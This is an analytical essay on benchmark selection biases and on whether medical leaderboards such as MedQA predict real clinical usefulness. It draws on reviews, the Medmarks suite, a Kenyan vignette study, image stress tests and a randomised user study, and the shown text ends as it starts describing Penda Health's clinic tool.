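Operators and benchmark builders tend to favour tests with data that are easy to get, answers that software can grade, scores that separate the models, and a record of earlier use. These preferences are sensible, but each excludes a certain kind of work.

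A preference for available data leads benchmarks to under-represent confidential work, which includes much of medicine, law and management, because hospitals can't publish their patients' letters the way exam boards publish old papers. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 42.6% of the benchmarks reused data from earlier benchmarks, and 38.2% drew on human exams and other existing sources. Readily available data was the only source for 12.3% and a partial source for another 27.0%, though a different passage seems to give 27.0% as the total. In 55.2% of cases, however, the builders defined a range of tasks and deliberately picked at least some items from it.

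Automatic grading makes it harder to include tasks with many acceptable answers. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of the benchmarks scored at least some answers by exact match with a key, and 40.7% used exact match alone. Only 13.0% used any human ratings. IFEval is an extreme case because its software checks only whether an answer has the requested format or keyword, so a discharge summary with the requested headings would pass even if it gave the wrong dose.

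This is changing as benchmark builders use language models to grade free text. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers that introduced or updated benchmarks between January 2022 and August 2026. The share that used LLM judges rose from 25.8% in the first eight months of 2024 to 40.3% in the same months of 2026, while the share that used human judges fell from 9.8% to 4.7%. LLM judges make it affordable to test how well models write letters and reports, provided the judges mark roughly as a professional would.

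Requiring benchmarks to separate the best models makes routine tasks less likely to be included. For the October index, Artificial Analysis took a set of 70 physics questions and removed the 30 that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts. This makes sense for a ranking, but most of the hospital's work is routine and requires reliability. If one model copies a medicine list correctly 99% of the time and another 99.9%, the first will make ten mistakes in a thousand letters and the second will make one. Both would score near 100% on a copying benchmark, so an operator might well drop it as saturated.

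A benchmark that has been used before is convenient because a new model's score can be compared with many older ones. Epoch AI takes some of its results from benchmarks run by other organisations, and among these it prefers the ones that practitioners and researchers widely refer to, though it also looks for rigour and economic value. This preference puts fields that nobody has tested before at a disadvantage. Reusing questions from earlier benchmarks can also spread errors, because any mistakes in them are copied into the new benchmark. In the review by Bean and colleagues, benchmark builders who took all their tasks from a single source most often took them from another benchmark.

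Builders seldom check how these choices affect their results. As noted earlier, 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, but the reviewers counted generously, accepting even a suggestion that a benchmark's design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. These percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them read the same article. The review also stops at 2024 and covers machine-learning and language-processing conferences, so it misses benchmarks that doctors published in medical journals.

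### Which professions have benchmarks?

Wang also recorded which fields each benchmark covers. The table gives each field's share of the papers from January to August. A paper can count towards several fields.

| Field | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 16.0% | 19.7% |
| Healthcare and biomedicine | 10.3% | 12.8% |
| Finance and business | 6.1% | 11.6% |
| Engineering | 3.6% | 8.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 6.8% |
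| Law and public policy | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Education | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Researchers posted 736 papers with health benchmarks in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 149 for education. A shortage of benchmarks therefore doesn't explain why a general leaderboard has no medical test, though it could better explain why one has nothing that resembles teachers' work.

The counts don't show how good the benchmarks are or whether anyone uses them. A language model assigned the labels. Wang checked a random sample of 100 papers and confirmed that 99 belonged in the collection, but did not measure how often the model put a paper in the wrong field.

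### Convenience and self-interest

A developer who chooses which results to put in a launch announcement has a product to sell, whereas an operator who borrows an exam to save time isn't trying to help any particular company. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) argue in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that press releases and company blogs have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where people learn what the best models can do, and that developers use them to highlight results on benchmarks of their choice.

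Developers have many benchmark results to choose from when they announce a model. When Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index, six models led at least one of its nine benchmarks. Kimi K3.1 Pro was first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that models carry out by typing commands, so its developer could truthfully announce a first place even though the model was 12 points behind the leader on the whole index.

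A simple calculation shows how little a table of wins can mean. Suppose a developer tests its model against an equally good rival on 20 benchmarks, and each model has an even chance of winning each one. The developer then publishes eight results. The chance that it has at least eight wins to publish is 87%. If its model is weaker and has only a 40% chance on each benchmark, it can still fill the table with wins 58% of the time. (This treats the results as independent.)

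It's hard to tell from outside why a developer left a benchmark out. The model may have done badly, or the benchmark may have been saturated. To measure selective reporting, a researcher would need to get the missing scores and check whether they were less flattering than the published ones. Independent testers help because they run every model on the same benchmarks.

Independent testers have commercial ties too, however. Cognition, which sells an AI programmer, made FrontierCode 2.0, and Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, made the original AutomationBench. Together these carry 20% of the weight in the Artificial Analysis index. That isn't evidence of bias, but outsiders can't easily check for it because the test tasks are private. For the same reason, the hospital can't see how closely the tests resemble its own work. Public samples help, and Artificial Analysis publishes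 some for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience.

### Users who distrust the rankings

Readers know about some of these problems and consult leaderboards anyway. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists, most of them doctoral students. Seven relied mainly on recommendations from colleagues when they chose a model. They trusted independent testers less than colleagues, and trusted the companies that sell the models least. Seven also knew that developers can tune a model to a fixed benchmark.

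Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that all eight participants distrusted rankings but still used them as "weak priors", or a rough way to narrow the choice. This seems overstated, because by their own counts only three participants described using a leaderboard as a filter, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards before the study. The interviews also can't show how common any of this is, because they covered only eight people, recruited through one university department and its contacts.

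They do suggest one reason old benchmarks stay in use. All three participants who worked on language processing said that reviewers expect a comparison with the best existing models, and one said they relied heavily on earlier papers to decide what to compare with. The others, who worked in fields such as privacy and user interface design, felt no such pressure.

All eight preferred rankings based on votes to rankings based on benchmarks, partly because the requests come from real users. Four wanted to know who the voters were, five wanted separate scores for different tasks, and seven wanted to see what each model costs.

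### The case for a fixed, shared test

Hugging Face's experience in 2023 is a good argument for existing leaderboards. When each developer chose its own questions and settings, nobody could compare the results. A cheap shared test will be unsuitable for many purposes, but its users can at least see which model did better on the same questions. If every hospital wrote its own test, each would learn more about how models handle its own letters, but almost nothing from other hospitals' results.

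Frequent improvements also make scores harder to compare over time. Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on the index in August 2026 but 51 in the September results from Artificial Analysis, because the tests had become harder. Raschka, who keeps a gallery of models with their index scores, therefore records the date of each score and warns that differences between versions can come from the tests as well as the models. In September Artificial Analysis said it had held back updates to keep the index stable while companies launched major models. It now also publishes a Progress Index for following models over time.

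A different committee would not produce a neutral list either. Tasks chosen by surgeons could mislead a psychiatrist. Lambert (2026) argues in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that developers know much more about raising scores than anyone knows about creating meaningful tests for the best models.

These are good reasons for a fixed list, but not for preferring the lists that operators use now. Doctors could agree on a fixed set of tasks just as well as computer scientists can. The cost argument is harder to answer, because doctors' time is expensive and exams come with free answer keys.

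If no list can be neutral, operators can at least say what theirs omits. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders state which parts of a skill they test and which they leave out. Artificial Analysis does some of this by describing its index as mainly text-based and in English, and HELM's grid showed what was untested as empty cells. A medical leaderboard could list the main jobs in a hospital and mark the ones it doesn't test. The staff member who wanted help with discharge summaries would then learn, before reading the ranking, that it doesn't cover them.

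## What do medical leaderboards test, and what do they leave out?

The Open Medical-LLM Leaderboard, which the hospital's staff member consulted, draws entirely on four existing question sets. For every question, the model picks an answer from a short list.

### Four sets of questions

MedQA comes from the medical licensing exams of the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. It has 12,723 questions in English and about 48,000 in Chinese, and the leaderboard uses the American ones. A typical question describes a patient and asks for a diagnosis or treatment. In an invented example, a 58-year-old man has had crushing chest pain for an hour, his ECG shows damage to the lower wall of the heart, and the model has to choose which artery is most likely blocked.

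MedMCQA has more than 194,000 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, from two Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. The questions cover 21 subjects, including anaesthesia and dentistry.

PubMedQA tests whether a model can draw a conclusion from the abstract of a research article, answering yes, no or maybe. One of its questions, which Sayed and Schuldt quote, is whether mitochondria help reshape the leaves of the lace plant when some of its cells die, something few hospital doctors will ever need to know.

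From MMLU, the general knowledge test, medical leaderboards take the multiple-choice questions on subjects such as anatomy, medical genetics and professional medicine.

Other medical leaderboards use the same sets. MIRAGE tests whether models answer better when they can first search medical texts, and ClinicBench covers a wider range of medical tasks. The table is based on Sayed and Schuldt's comparison.

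| Question set | Open Medical-LLM | MIRAGE | ClinicBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MedMCQA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PubMedQA | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| MMLU (medical part) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| BioASQ (questions on research articles) | No | Yes | No |

The four sets make up the whole of the first leaderboard and four-fifths of the second. They matter less in ClinicBench, which has 17 data sets according to *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026). Even MedHELM, which clinicians helped to build, includes 1,000 MedQA questions in version 4.0.0, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MedHELM MedQA*. If a model leads on several of these leaderboards, that is largely the same result published more than once, though the hospital might take it as several independent recommendations.

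A ranking of models by MedQA is quite close to a ranking by general ability. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) compared models' scores on many benchmarks and found that MedQA had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with other medical question sets and 0.87 with general tests, which include programming and school mathematics. PubMedQA is the exception, with correlations below 0.5 for both groups.

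### How much of the work is missing?

*A Systematic Review of Testing and Evaluation of Healthcare Applications*, by Bedi, Liu and colleagues, covered 519 studies from 2022 to 2024 that tested language models for health care. The medical journal JAMA later published it. Only 5% of the studies used data from the care of real patients. Almost 45% tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing-exam questions, and another 19.5% tested diagnosis. (These figures come from *Systematic Review of 519 Evaluations of LLMs Used in Healthcare*, a summary by OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search engine for doctors.) Bedi and colleagues found that researchers had neglected administrative tasks such as assigning billing codes and writing prescriptions.

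Alaa and colleagues examined the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the previous five years. Of these, 60% used public benchmarks based on medical exams, most often MedQA. The other 40% used hospital data, which seems hard to reconcile with the 5% in the JAMA review. The difference may partly be because the most cited papers had better data than the average study. The two teams may also have defined "real" data differently.

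The 5% figure is also becoming outdated. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology* found that 24% of 187 studies used real patient data, although another 26% didn't describe their sources well enough to tell. The share was 32% in *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, which covered only 31 studies. Single specialties may differ from medicine as a whole, so these reviews don't prove that practice has improved. But large benchmarks based on real material now exist. *BRIDGE*, from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, has 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages, and its operators had tested 107 models by April 2026. NOHARM, which appeared in July, uses 1,100 real cases and about 13,000 annotations by doctors to measure how much harm a model's advice could do (Fortune, 2026).

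A benchmark can use real patient records and still ask only multiple-choice questions about them, so real data alone wouldn't solve the hospital's problem. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* reviewed 157 studies of medical systems that look up documents before they answer. Of these studies, 57% tested question answering and 15% tested writing summaries or reports.

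To find out which skills MedQA misses, Kim and Yoon collected 702 results for 85 models from 168 studies of clinical tasks and checked how well benchmark scores predicted them. MedQA was the best predictor of 15 benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.59. It predicted results well for treatment, clinical knowledge and diagnosis, but considerably worse for communication with patients, overall management and extracting information from clinical text. Kim and Yoon say it also fails to capture care over time. Their evidence probably overstates how well MedQA predicts clinical performance, because 66% of the "clinical" results also came from multiple-choice questions.

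The exam format explains much of this. An exam question gives the model every fact it needs in one paragraph, and few others. To write a discharge summary, a model has to find the important facts in a record that may run to hundreds of pages, notice when two entries give different doses, and leave out most of what it has read. A message to a patient has to be correct, but it also has to be easy to understand and make clear when to come back. Billing codes have to match what the notes say was done, which may differ from the textbook care for that disease. Exam questions also leave out follow-up, where a doctor who started someone on a blood pressure tablet finds out a month later whether it worked and changes the plan if it didn't.

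Alaa and colleagues suggest checking coverage by comparing how often each disease, drug and procedure occurs in a hospital's records with how often it occurs in the benchmark. This would reveal, for example, a test with too many rare syndromes and too little diabetes. However, a test could include every disease in the right proportion and still contain no letters, so the hospital would also need its own count of letters, notes and billing codes.

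### A broader suite

Medmarks is an attempt to cover more of this work with data that anyone can download. Its builders come from the company Sophont, the research community MedARC and the AI infrastructure company Prime Intellect. Sophont's *Medmarks v0.1, a new LLM benchmark suite of medical tasks* describes the first version, which had 20 benchmarks and 46 models. By May 2026 Medmarks had 30 benchmarks and 61 models. MedARC's *Medmarks* repository lists 18 benchmarks with answers that software can check and 12 open-ended ones. The 18 include MedQA, MedMCQA, PubMedQA and a PubMedQA-derived test of invented medical facts.

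The table shows the closest that Medmarks comes to the missing work.

| Work | A related test in Medmarks | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Writing notes | Write a clinical note from the transcript of a consultation | 210 |
| Answering patients | Reply in a health conversation (HealthBench) | 5,000 |
| Billing | Multiple-choice questions about diagnosis codes | 6,000 |
| Using the patient's record | Carry out tasks in an electronic record system | 600 |
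| Follow-up over time | Answer questions about long, invented patient records | 1,200 |

This improves on four sets of exam questions, and the note-writing test is fairly close to what the hospital wants. The last row is the weakest, since reading about a patient's history is not the same as managing it. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that the suite still consists mostly of single questions with single answers, does little to test safety and fairness, and leaves out images.

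Medmarks uses only data without access restrictions, so that other researchers can repeat the work. This excludes several well-known collections of real hospital records, which are available only to researchers who apply for access. Outsiders can check every question in Medmarks, but a suite limited to unrestricted data will always have trouble including real discharge summaries.

The broader selection changed the ranking. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tasks, ahead of 70 other entries (some models are listed more than once, with different settings). On the open-ended tasks it came eighth of the 12 models tested, and GPT-5.2 came first. For those 12 models, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.55, lower than the 0.73 that Epoch AI finds for a typical pair of benchmarks. Some of the difference could be due to the grading. Language models graded the open-ended answers,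 and an OpenAI model was a judge on most of these tests, which may have helped OpenAI's models take the top two places. All these models are now well behind the best, so the result is useful as evidence about the benchmarks but not for choosing which model to buy.

### Scenarios from Kenya

The four common sets also leave out most countries and languages. MedMCQA and the American part of MedQA use English-language questions from medical exams in two countries. In the ophthalmology review, only 13% of the studies tested models in more than one language.

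Doctors outside the United States may see different diseases and may lack the drugs or scanners needed for the treatments in an American exam, so a treatment that is correct in principle may be useless in a rural clinic. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built for such conditions. The researchers asked 145 nurses in three Kenyan counties to write scenarios based on their work, and received 7,606. Kenyan doctors rejected the unsuitable ones and answered the rest as if they were advising a nurse. The researchers then gave five models 507 of the scenarios, covering 12 areas including newborn care, mental health and gender-based violence.

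Six experienced Kenyan family physicians rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria without being told who had written them. On agreement with medical guidelines, the doctors' answers averaged 2.86 and the models' between 4.25 and 4.72. The models' answers also scored higher for avoiding harm. Even on attention to local culture and resources, the answers from OpenAI's o3 scored 4.86 and the doctors' 4.33.

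The comparison with doctors was somewhat lopsided. The doctors wrote their answers by hand in 10 to 15 minutes, and more than half of them had less than a year's experience. The researchers told the models to answer as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya and to use local guidelines. The doctors also had some guidance on what to include, but they didn't see the marking criteria. The physicians who judged the answers may also have been able to recognise the models' answers by their style.

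But the models coped with scenarios that weren't written by American examiners. A gap in a leaderboard's coverage is therefore a reason to test a model, but it doesn't show that the model will fail. The five models' results also overlapped so much that they give a Kenyan clinic little basis for choosing among them.

The study fills a geographic gap, but its models answered in English because Kenyan nurses train and keep their records in English. Mwaniki and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models do worse in African languages. A clinic that wants a model to talk to patients in Swahili would still have to test that itself.

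### A perfect score on MedQA

In September 2026, OpenEvidence announced that its new model, Darwin, had correctly answered all 660 MedQA questions it was given. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*.

On 660 questions, those three scores correspond to two, five and six mistakes. If two equally good models make two mistakes between them, the same model will make both half the time, so Darwin's lead over Claude Fable 5 could easily be chance. A split of six to none would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, which is some evidence that Darwin is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at these questions. Even so, a difference of less than one percentage point seems unlikely to matter to a hospital. The usual English test set is larger, with 1,273 questions.

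OpenEvidence similarly announced in August 2025 that one of its models had scored 100% on the US licensing exam itself (Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model*). That December, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) independently tested the company's product on MedQA in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. It scored 89.6%, against 96.2% for GPT-5. The two results may not conflict, because the product doctors use may not run the model in the announcement. Buyers should still ask whether a published score is for the product or for a different model.

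Kucharski reports in *Benchmark bickering* that OpenEvidence objected to the independent comparison, arguing that other companies' models had already seen common benchmark questions and their answers. That is a reasonable complaint about MedQA, whose questions have been public for years, but it applies equally to the perfect score the company later advertised. OpenEvidence has a stronger point when it cautions that the September results show models working alone, whereas doctors use its tools to aid their own judgement.

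Results from Mercor, a company that sells data to AI developers, suggest that models may score higher on familiar questions. Mercor wrote 200 new questions to extend a public medical test with images. The five models it lists scored 12 to 21 points lower on the new questions than on the original test. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best of the five on the original, came third on the extension. The new questions may just be harder, and 200 are too few to reliably rank models this close together. But if difficulty were the only cause, the drops would probably be more similar.

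Harder exam questions don't stay hard for long either. MedXpertQA covers 17 specialties and has about ten answer choices per question. In May 2026, Warner and colleagues called it largely unsolved because the models they tested averaged 24%. Four months later, Darwin scored 72.8%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

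Some buyers can still use MedQA to rule out small models that score poorly. A hospital that isn't allowed to send patient data to an outside company may need a small model that runs on its own computers, and small models' MedQA scores still differ a good deal. The average score in Medmarks, which includes many small models, was 78%.

Testers can also change old questions to see whether a model's answers stay consistent. Warner and colleagues shuffled the order of the options in a set of 100 unusual medical questions. Grok 4's score varied by 11 percentage points between runs, compared with 2 points when the order stayed the same. A model that changes its diagnosis when the options are reordered may be unreliable in other ways, which an ordinary MedQA score wouldn't reveal.

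### The case for exam questions

Professional examiners wrote and checked the exam questions, and each has an agreed answer, so nobody has to decide afterwards whether a model's answer was good enough. Two doctors might argue about the best wording of a discharge summary, but they will usually agree about which artery is blocked. A buyer can therefore be sure that a difference in scores doesn't come from a change of markers. But examiners have to avoid cases where good doctors disagree, and such cases are common on the wards.

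Checkable tests are also cheap. Warner and colleagues ran the open model gpt-oss-120b, on its medium setting, through all the checkable tests in Medmarks for about $11 of computing. In the Kenyan study, two physicians rated each of roughly 3,000 answers on 11 criteria, for a total of more than 66,000 ratings. A leaderboard that adds a new model every week can't easily repeat that work for each one.

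The best argument for exam-based benchmarks is that competence requires knowledge. Alaa and colleagues point out that licensing exams check whether a doctor has the basic knowledge needed to practise. A model that misses a dangerous drug interaction can't be trusted to write a medicine list, however clear its prose. MedQA was also the best predictor of clinical results in Kim and Yoon's analysis. But GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, came close with a correlation of 0.54, so it is doubtful how much of MedQA's predictive power comes from medical knowledge.

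The argument supports using exams to set a minimum score. The hospital could rule out any model that scores below, say, 90% on MedQA, and then choose among the rest by the quality of their letters. Nearly all the leading models would pass, so the exam would barely help it choose between them.

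## Does a high score on medical benchmarks predict usefulness in practice?

A hospital can sensibly use an exam as a minimum standard only if models that score higher on it also tend to do better at the hospital's own work. They may not if the exam tests different tasks, or if it tests the right knowledge in an easier form, with multiple-choice options and every relevant fact supplied. A model that can answer correctly may also fail to help the people who use it. Better-chosen benchmarks would address the mismatch in tasks, and more realistic questions would address the format, but finding out how well people use a model requires observing them as they use it.

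### From exam questions to patient notes

Alaa and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on MedQA exam questions with its accuracy on matching real cases from a large academic medical centre. To find those cases, they classified the correct answer to each question as a drug or a diagnosis and looked up its code in a standard vocabulary, RxNorm for drugs and SNOMED for diagnoses. They then searched for ten progress notes (the notes doctors write while looking after a patient) with that drug or diagnosis under "Assessment and Plan". For metformin, a diabetes drug, the search would return notes on ten patients whose doctors had put metformin in the plan.

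They measured the link between the two with

α = P(right on a real case | right on the matched question).

α is a model's accuracy on the notes paired with the exam questions it answered correctly. If the exam predicted real decisions perfectly, α would be close to 1.

| Model | MedQA | All notes | α | Notes after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
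| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Chimera Llama | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Biomerge | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Orpomed | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.11 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.71 on the exam to 0.28 on the notes, with an α of 0.29. Llama 3's fell only from 0.54 to 0.48, with an α of 0.56. Alaa and colleagues point out that α was little higher than each model's accuracy on all the notes, and conclude that a right answer on the exam doesn't strongly predict a right decision on a similar patient.

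That comparison is unfair to the exam. The figure for all notes already includes the notes for questions the model got right, so for a model that gets most questions right it will always be fairly close to α. It is more informative to compare α with accuracy on the notes for questions the model got wrong. If m is a model's accuracy on MedQA and r its accuracy on all the notes, and every question has ten notes, that accuracy is

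(r − αm) / (1 − m).

The last column of the table gives the results, which are approximate because the published figures are rounded. PMY MedLlama was right on 45% of the real cases when it had answered the exam question correctly, and on about 9% when it hadn't. For five of the seven models, the gap was at least 17 percentage points. A model's MedQA answers therefore did indicate which topics it would handle well in real notes, though perhaps partly because some conditions are easy to recognise anywhere.

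The hospital, however, wants to know which model is better, and MedQA scores did not help here. Across the seven models, the rank correlation between MedQA and the notes is practically zero (about −0.04), though with so few models, a moderately useful exam could also produce this result by chance. Alaa and colleagues write that GPT-4 came first on MedQA while Llama 3 did better on the notes. Their table shows PMY MedLlama ahead of GPT-4 on MedQA, but Llama 3 did come first on the notes after ranking sixth of seven on MedQA.

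### How far to trust the experiment

GPT-4 often gave no response to the real notes, which makes its low score hard to interpret. If GPT-4 skipped 42% of the notes and the researchers counted those as errors, its accuracy on the rest would have matched Llama 3's. A hospital can't use a model that doesn't respond. Changing the instructions might solve that problem, but it won't fix poor diagnostic ability.

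Matching cases by the answer is also crude. A patient with metformin in the plan may be in hospital with a broken hip, and the doctor may have just continued an old prescription. The exam question might be about choosing a first drug for someone newly diagnosed with diabetes. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that there may be better ways to define similar cases.

The exam also offered answer choices, which the notes didn't. When the researchers increased the number of choices in MedQA, every model's accuracy fell, so some of the drop between exam and notes is due to the format rather than the patients. All these models are also several generations old, so the figures aren't a reliable way to judge current ones.

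In a second part of the work, the researchers used software to pick out the medical concepts in each question and each note, and sorted the questions and notes into 15 clinical situations, such as making a diagnosis or considering a treatment's side effects. MedQA covered many of these situations but had too many questions on diagnosis and too few on treatment. The real notes also contained far more concepts than the exam questions, many of them irrelevant to the decision. This is good evidence that MedQA tests a narrower and tidier range of work than doctors face, which will remain true as models improve.

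### Exam scores next to practice scores

Researchers more often measure the gap by comparing scores on exams with scores on benchmarks that imitate clinical work. Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, reviewed 39 medical benchmarks, classing 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on questions in the style of the US licensing exam, but 45% to 69% on practice benchmarks. The reviewers call exam scores "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness".

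The range of scores on practice benchmarks rests on three examples. Models scored about 46% on DiagnosisArena, which has 1,113 cases from leading medical journals, and 60% on HealthBench's health conversations. The best result on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in a simulated record system, was about 70%. These percentages measure different things. HealthBench awards points against doctors' rubrics, so a model that earned 60% of the points may still have given safe and useful answers. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a low score on DiagnosisArena may only mean that the cases are hard.

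Knowledge tests can be as hard as practice tests. Gong and colleagues class MedXpertQA as a knowledge benchmark, yet the models in Medmarks averaged 24% on it, well below the "practice" range. The classification is also doubtful, because the practice group includes a set of questions from the Swedish medical licensing exam and another in the style of the American one. Gong and colleagues didn't pool the results because the benchmarks used such different measures. Their two ranges show that models had not yet mastered several realistic tests, but not how much of the difference between the ranges is due to realism.

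The same caution applies to a widely reported result from BRIDGE, the benchmark of clinical text in nine languages. *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (Medical Economics, 2026) contrasts scores of about 92 on medical exams with 44.8% for the top model on BRIDGE. A hospital can conclude that models still have trouble with real clinical text, but not that they lose half their ability in practice, because the exams and BRIDGE test different tasks and are scored differently.

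A comparison would be more informative if it kept the medical content the same and changed only the form of the test. Gong and colleagues cite work that did this with diagnosis. Models diagnosed 82% of cases correctly from a written summary, but only 62.7% when they had to get the facts by talking with a patient. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) describes research by Paul Hager and others in which performance was up to 15% lower on cases from real hospital records than on licensing exams, even though the models received information about the patients' symptoms.

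### What happens when the question changes

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) used stress tests to find out how models reach their answers. They took multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Each question pairs a short case history with a medical image, such as an X-ray or a photograph of a rash.

Removing the images lowered GPT-5's score from 81% to 68% on the NEJM questions, but only from 87% to 83% on the JAMA questions. The JAMA score is therefore not evidence that GPT-5 can interpret medical images, because the model could answer most of those questions without seeing any.

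The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 also scored over 37% without it. GPT-4o scored 3% because it usually refused to answer. Refusing would be the right response to a missing X-ray on a ward, but the benchmark gives no credit for it.

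A model could score 38% without having memorised the questions, since a doctor who had to guess would also favour common diseases and might beat 20%. Gu and colleagues replaced the four wrong options with options from unrelated questions. Without the image, GPT-5's score dropped to exactly 20%. The original options had apparently helped it guess, either because some looked more likely than others or because the model had seen the question before. With the image, the same change raised its score to 91%, as expected when all the wrong options are irrelevant.

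Shuffling the answer options gave weaker evidence. After the shuffle, GPT-5 got ten fewer of the 175 questions right without images and eight more right with images, but differences of that size could be due to chance.

The most worrying test used 40 questions whose answers depended closely on the image. Gu and colleagues replaced each image with one that made a different option correct, and left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 81% to 48%. They read this as a sign that models had learned to associate particular images with particular answers, though they concede that some of the new images may have been harder to interpret. Both models still did far better than chance, so they must have been using the new images at least some of the time.

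These tests show that a model can get part of its score from skills that are useless outside a multiple-choice exam. Eliminating wrong options, for example, doesn't help it write a discharge summary. But the tests also show real ability, because the images helped the leading models a great deal, and the researchers found that newer models did better even under the stricter conditions.

Somewhat newer models took the Spanish entrance exams for specialist training in January 2026. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models on 839 questions from medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. The best of the 12 combinations of model, setting and instructions answered 94.8% correctly. All 12 got the same 81% of the questions right, so only the other 19% could separate them.

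The study also compared how hard each question was for people and for models. The correlation was 0.40. It was 0.63 in a simulation that treated models as very strong exam candidates, who would make most of their mistakes on the questions that people also tend to get wrong. Some of the same questions are hard for both, but the differences are large enough that a score of 95% doesn't mean the same for a model as it would for a young doctor.

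Models again did worse on questions with an image, where the odds of a right answer were about a third of the odds on other questions. A model that gets 95% of the text questions right would get about 86% of the image questions right. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón caution that their results do not directly measure performance with patients.

### When people use the model

All these tests leave out the person using the model. Andrew Bean, who also led the review of 445 benchmarks, worked with Rebecca Payne and other researchers on a randomised study that included users (Nature Medicine, 2026). They used medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what condition the patient might have and what to do about it, such as staying at home or going to hospital.

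Working alone from the full scenario, models identified the condition in 95% of cases and chose the right action in 56%. Members of the public who consulted a model identified the condition in only 34% of cases and chose the right action in 44%. These participants did no better than those without a model, according to Raman and colleagues.

Raman and colleagues later used the study's data to estimate where the 61 points went. They changed one condition at a time.

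| Condition | Correct condition identified | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads a doctor's complete description | 95% | |
| Model reads one message written by a participant | 83% | 12 points |
| Model has a whole conversation with a participant | 64% | 19 points |
| Participant names the condition afterwards | 34% | 30 points |

The first two losses concern the information the model receives. People left out symptoms or described them imprecisely, and conversation made the problem worse instead of filling the gaps. Benchmark builders could reproduce this by using messages from ordinary people and testing whole conversations. If the researchers had changed the conditions in a different order, the split between 12 and 19 might have been different, but the total would still be 31.

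The remaining 30 points were lost in the interaction between the model and the participant. *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* (Raman et al., 2026), a summary for general readers, attributes this loss to whether patients follow what the model tells them, which it says no benchmark can observe. That seems too strong. The study measured whether participants could name the condition, so the 30 points may include conversations in which the model mentioned the right condition but didn't make it stand out from several others. A clearer answer might have prevented some of those failures, and a benchmark can reward clarity, but researchers would still have to show the answers to people to find out whether clarity helps.

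The result casts doubt on the idea that experts can fix benchmarks by writing better questions. Three physicians wrote the scenarios and four others reviewed them, and the seven averaged 24 years of experience. Their scenarios were no doubt medically sound, but a worried person at home can't supply a doctor's complete description, and no one can know from medical training alone how that person will read the reply.

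Gong and colleagues cite randomised research in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' clinical reasoning, although GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians. A doctor may ignore a good suggestion because earlier ones were poor, or may never ask the question that would have produced it.

Information lost in conversation with a patient is less of a concern for the hospital, because the model reads the record directly and a doctor checks its letter. But the doctor still has to notice a wrong dose in a fluent draft at the end of a long shift, and an exam score doesn't measure how often doctors miss such errors.

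### A safety net in Nairobi

The best evidence that language models can improve care comes from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that checks the officers' notes during the visit.

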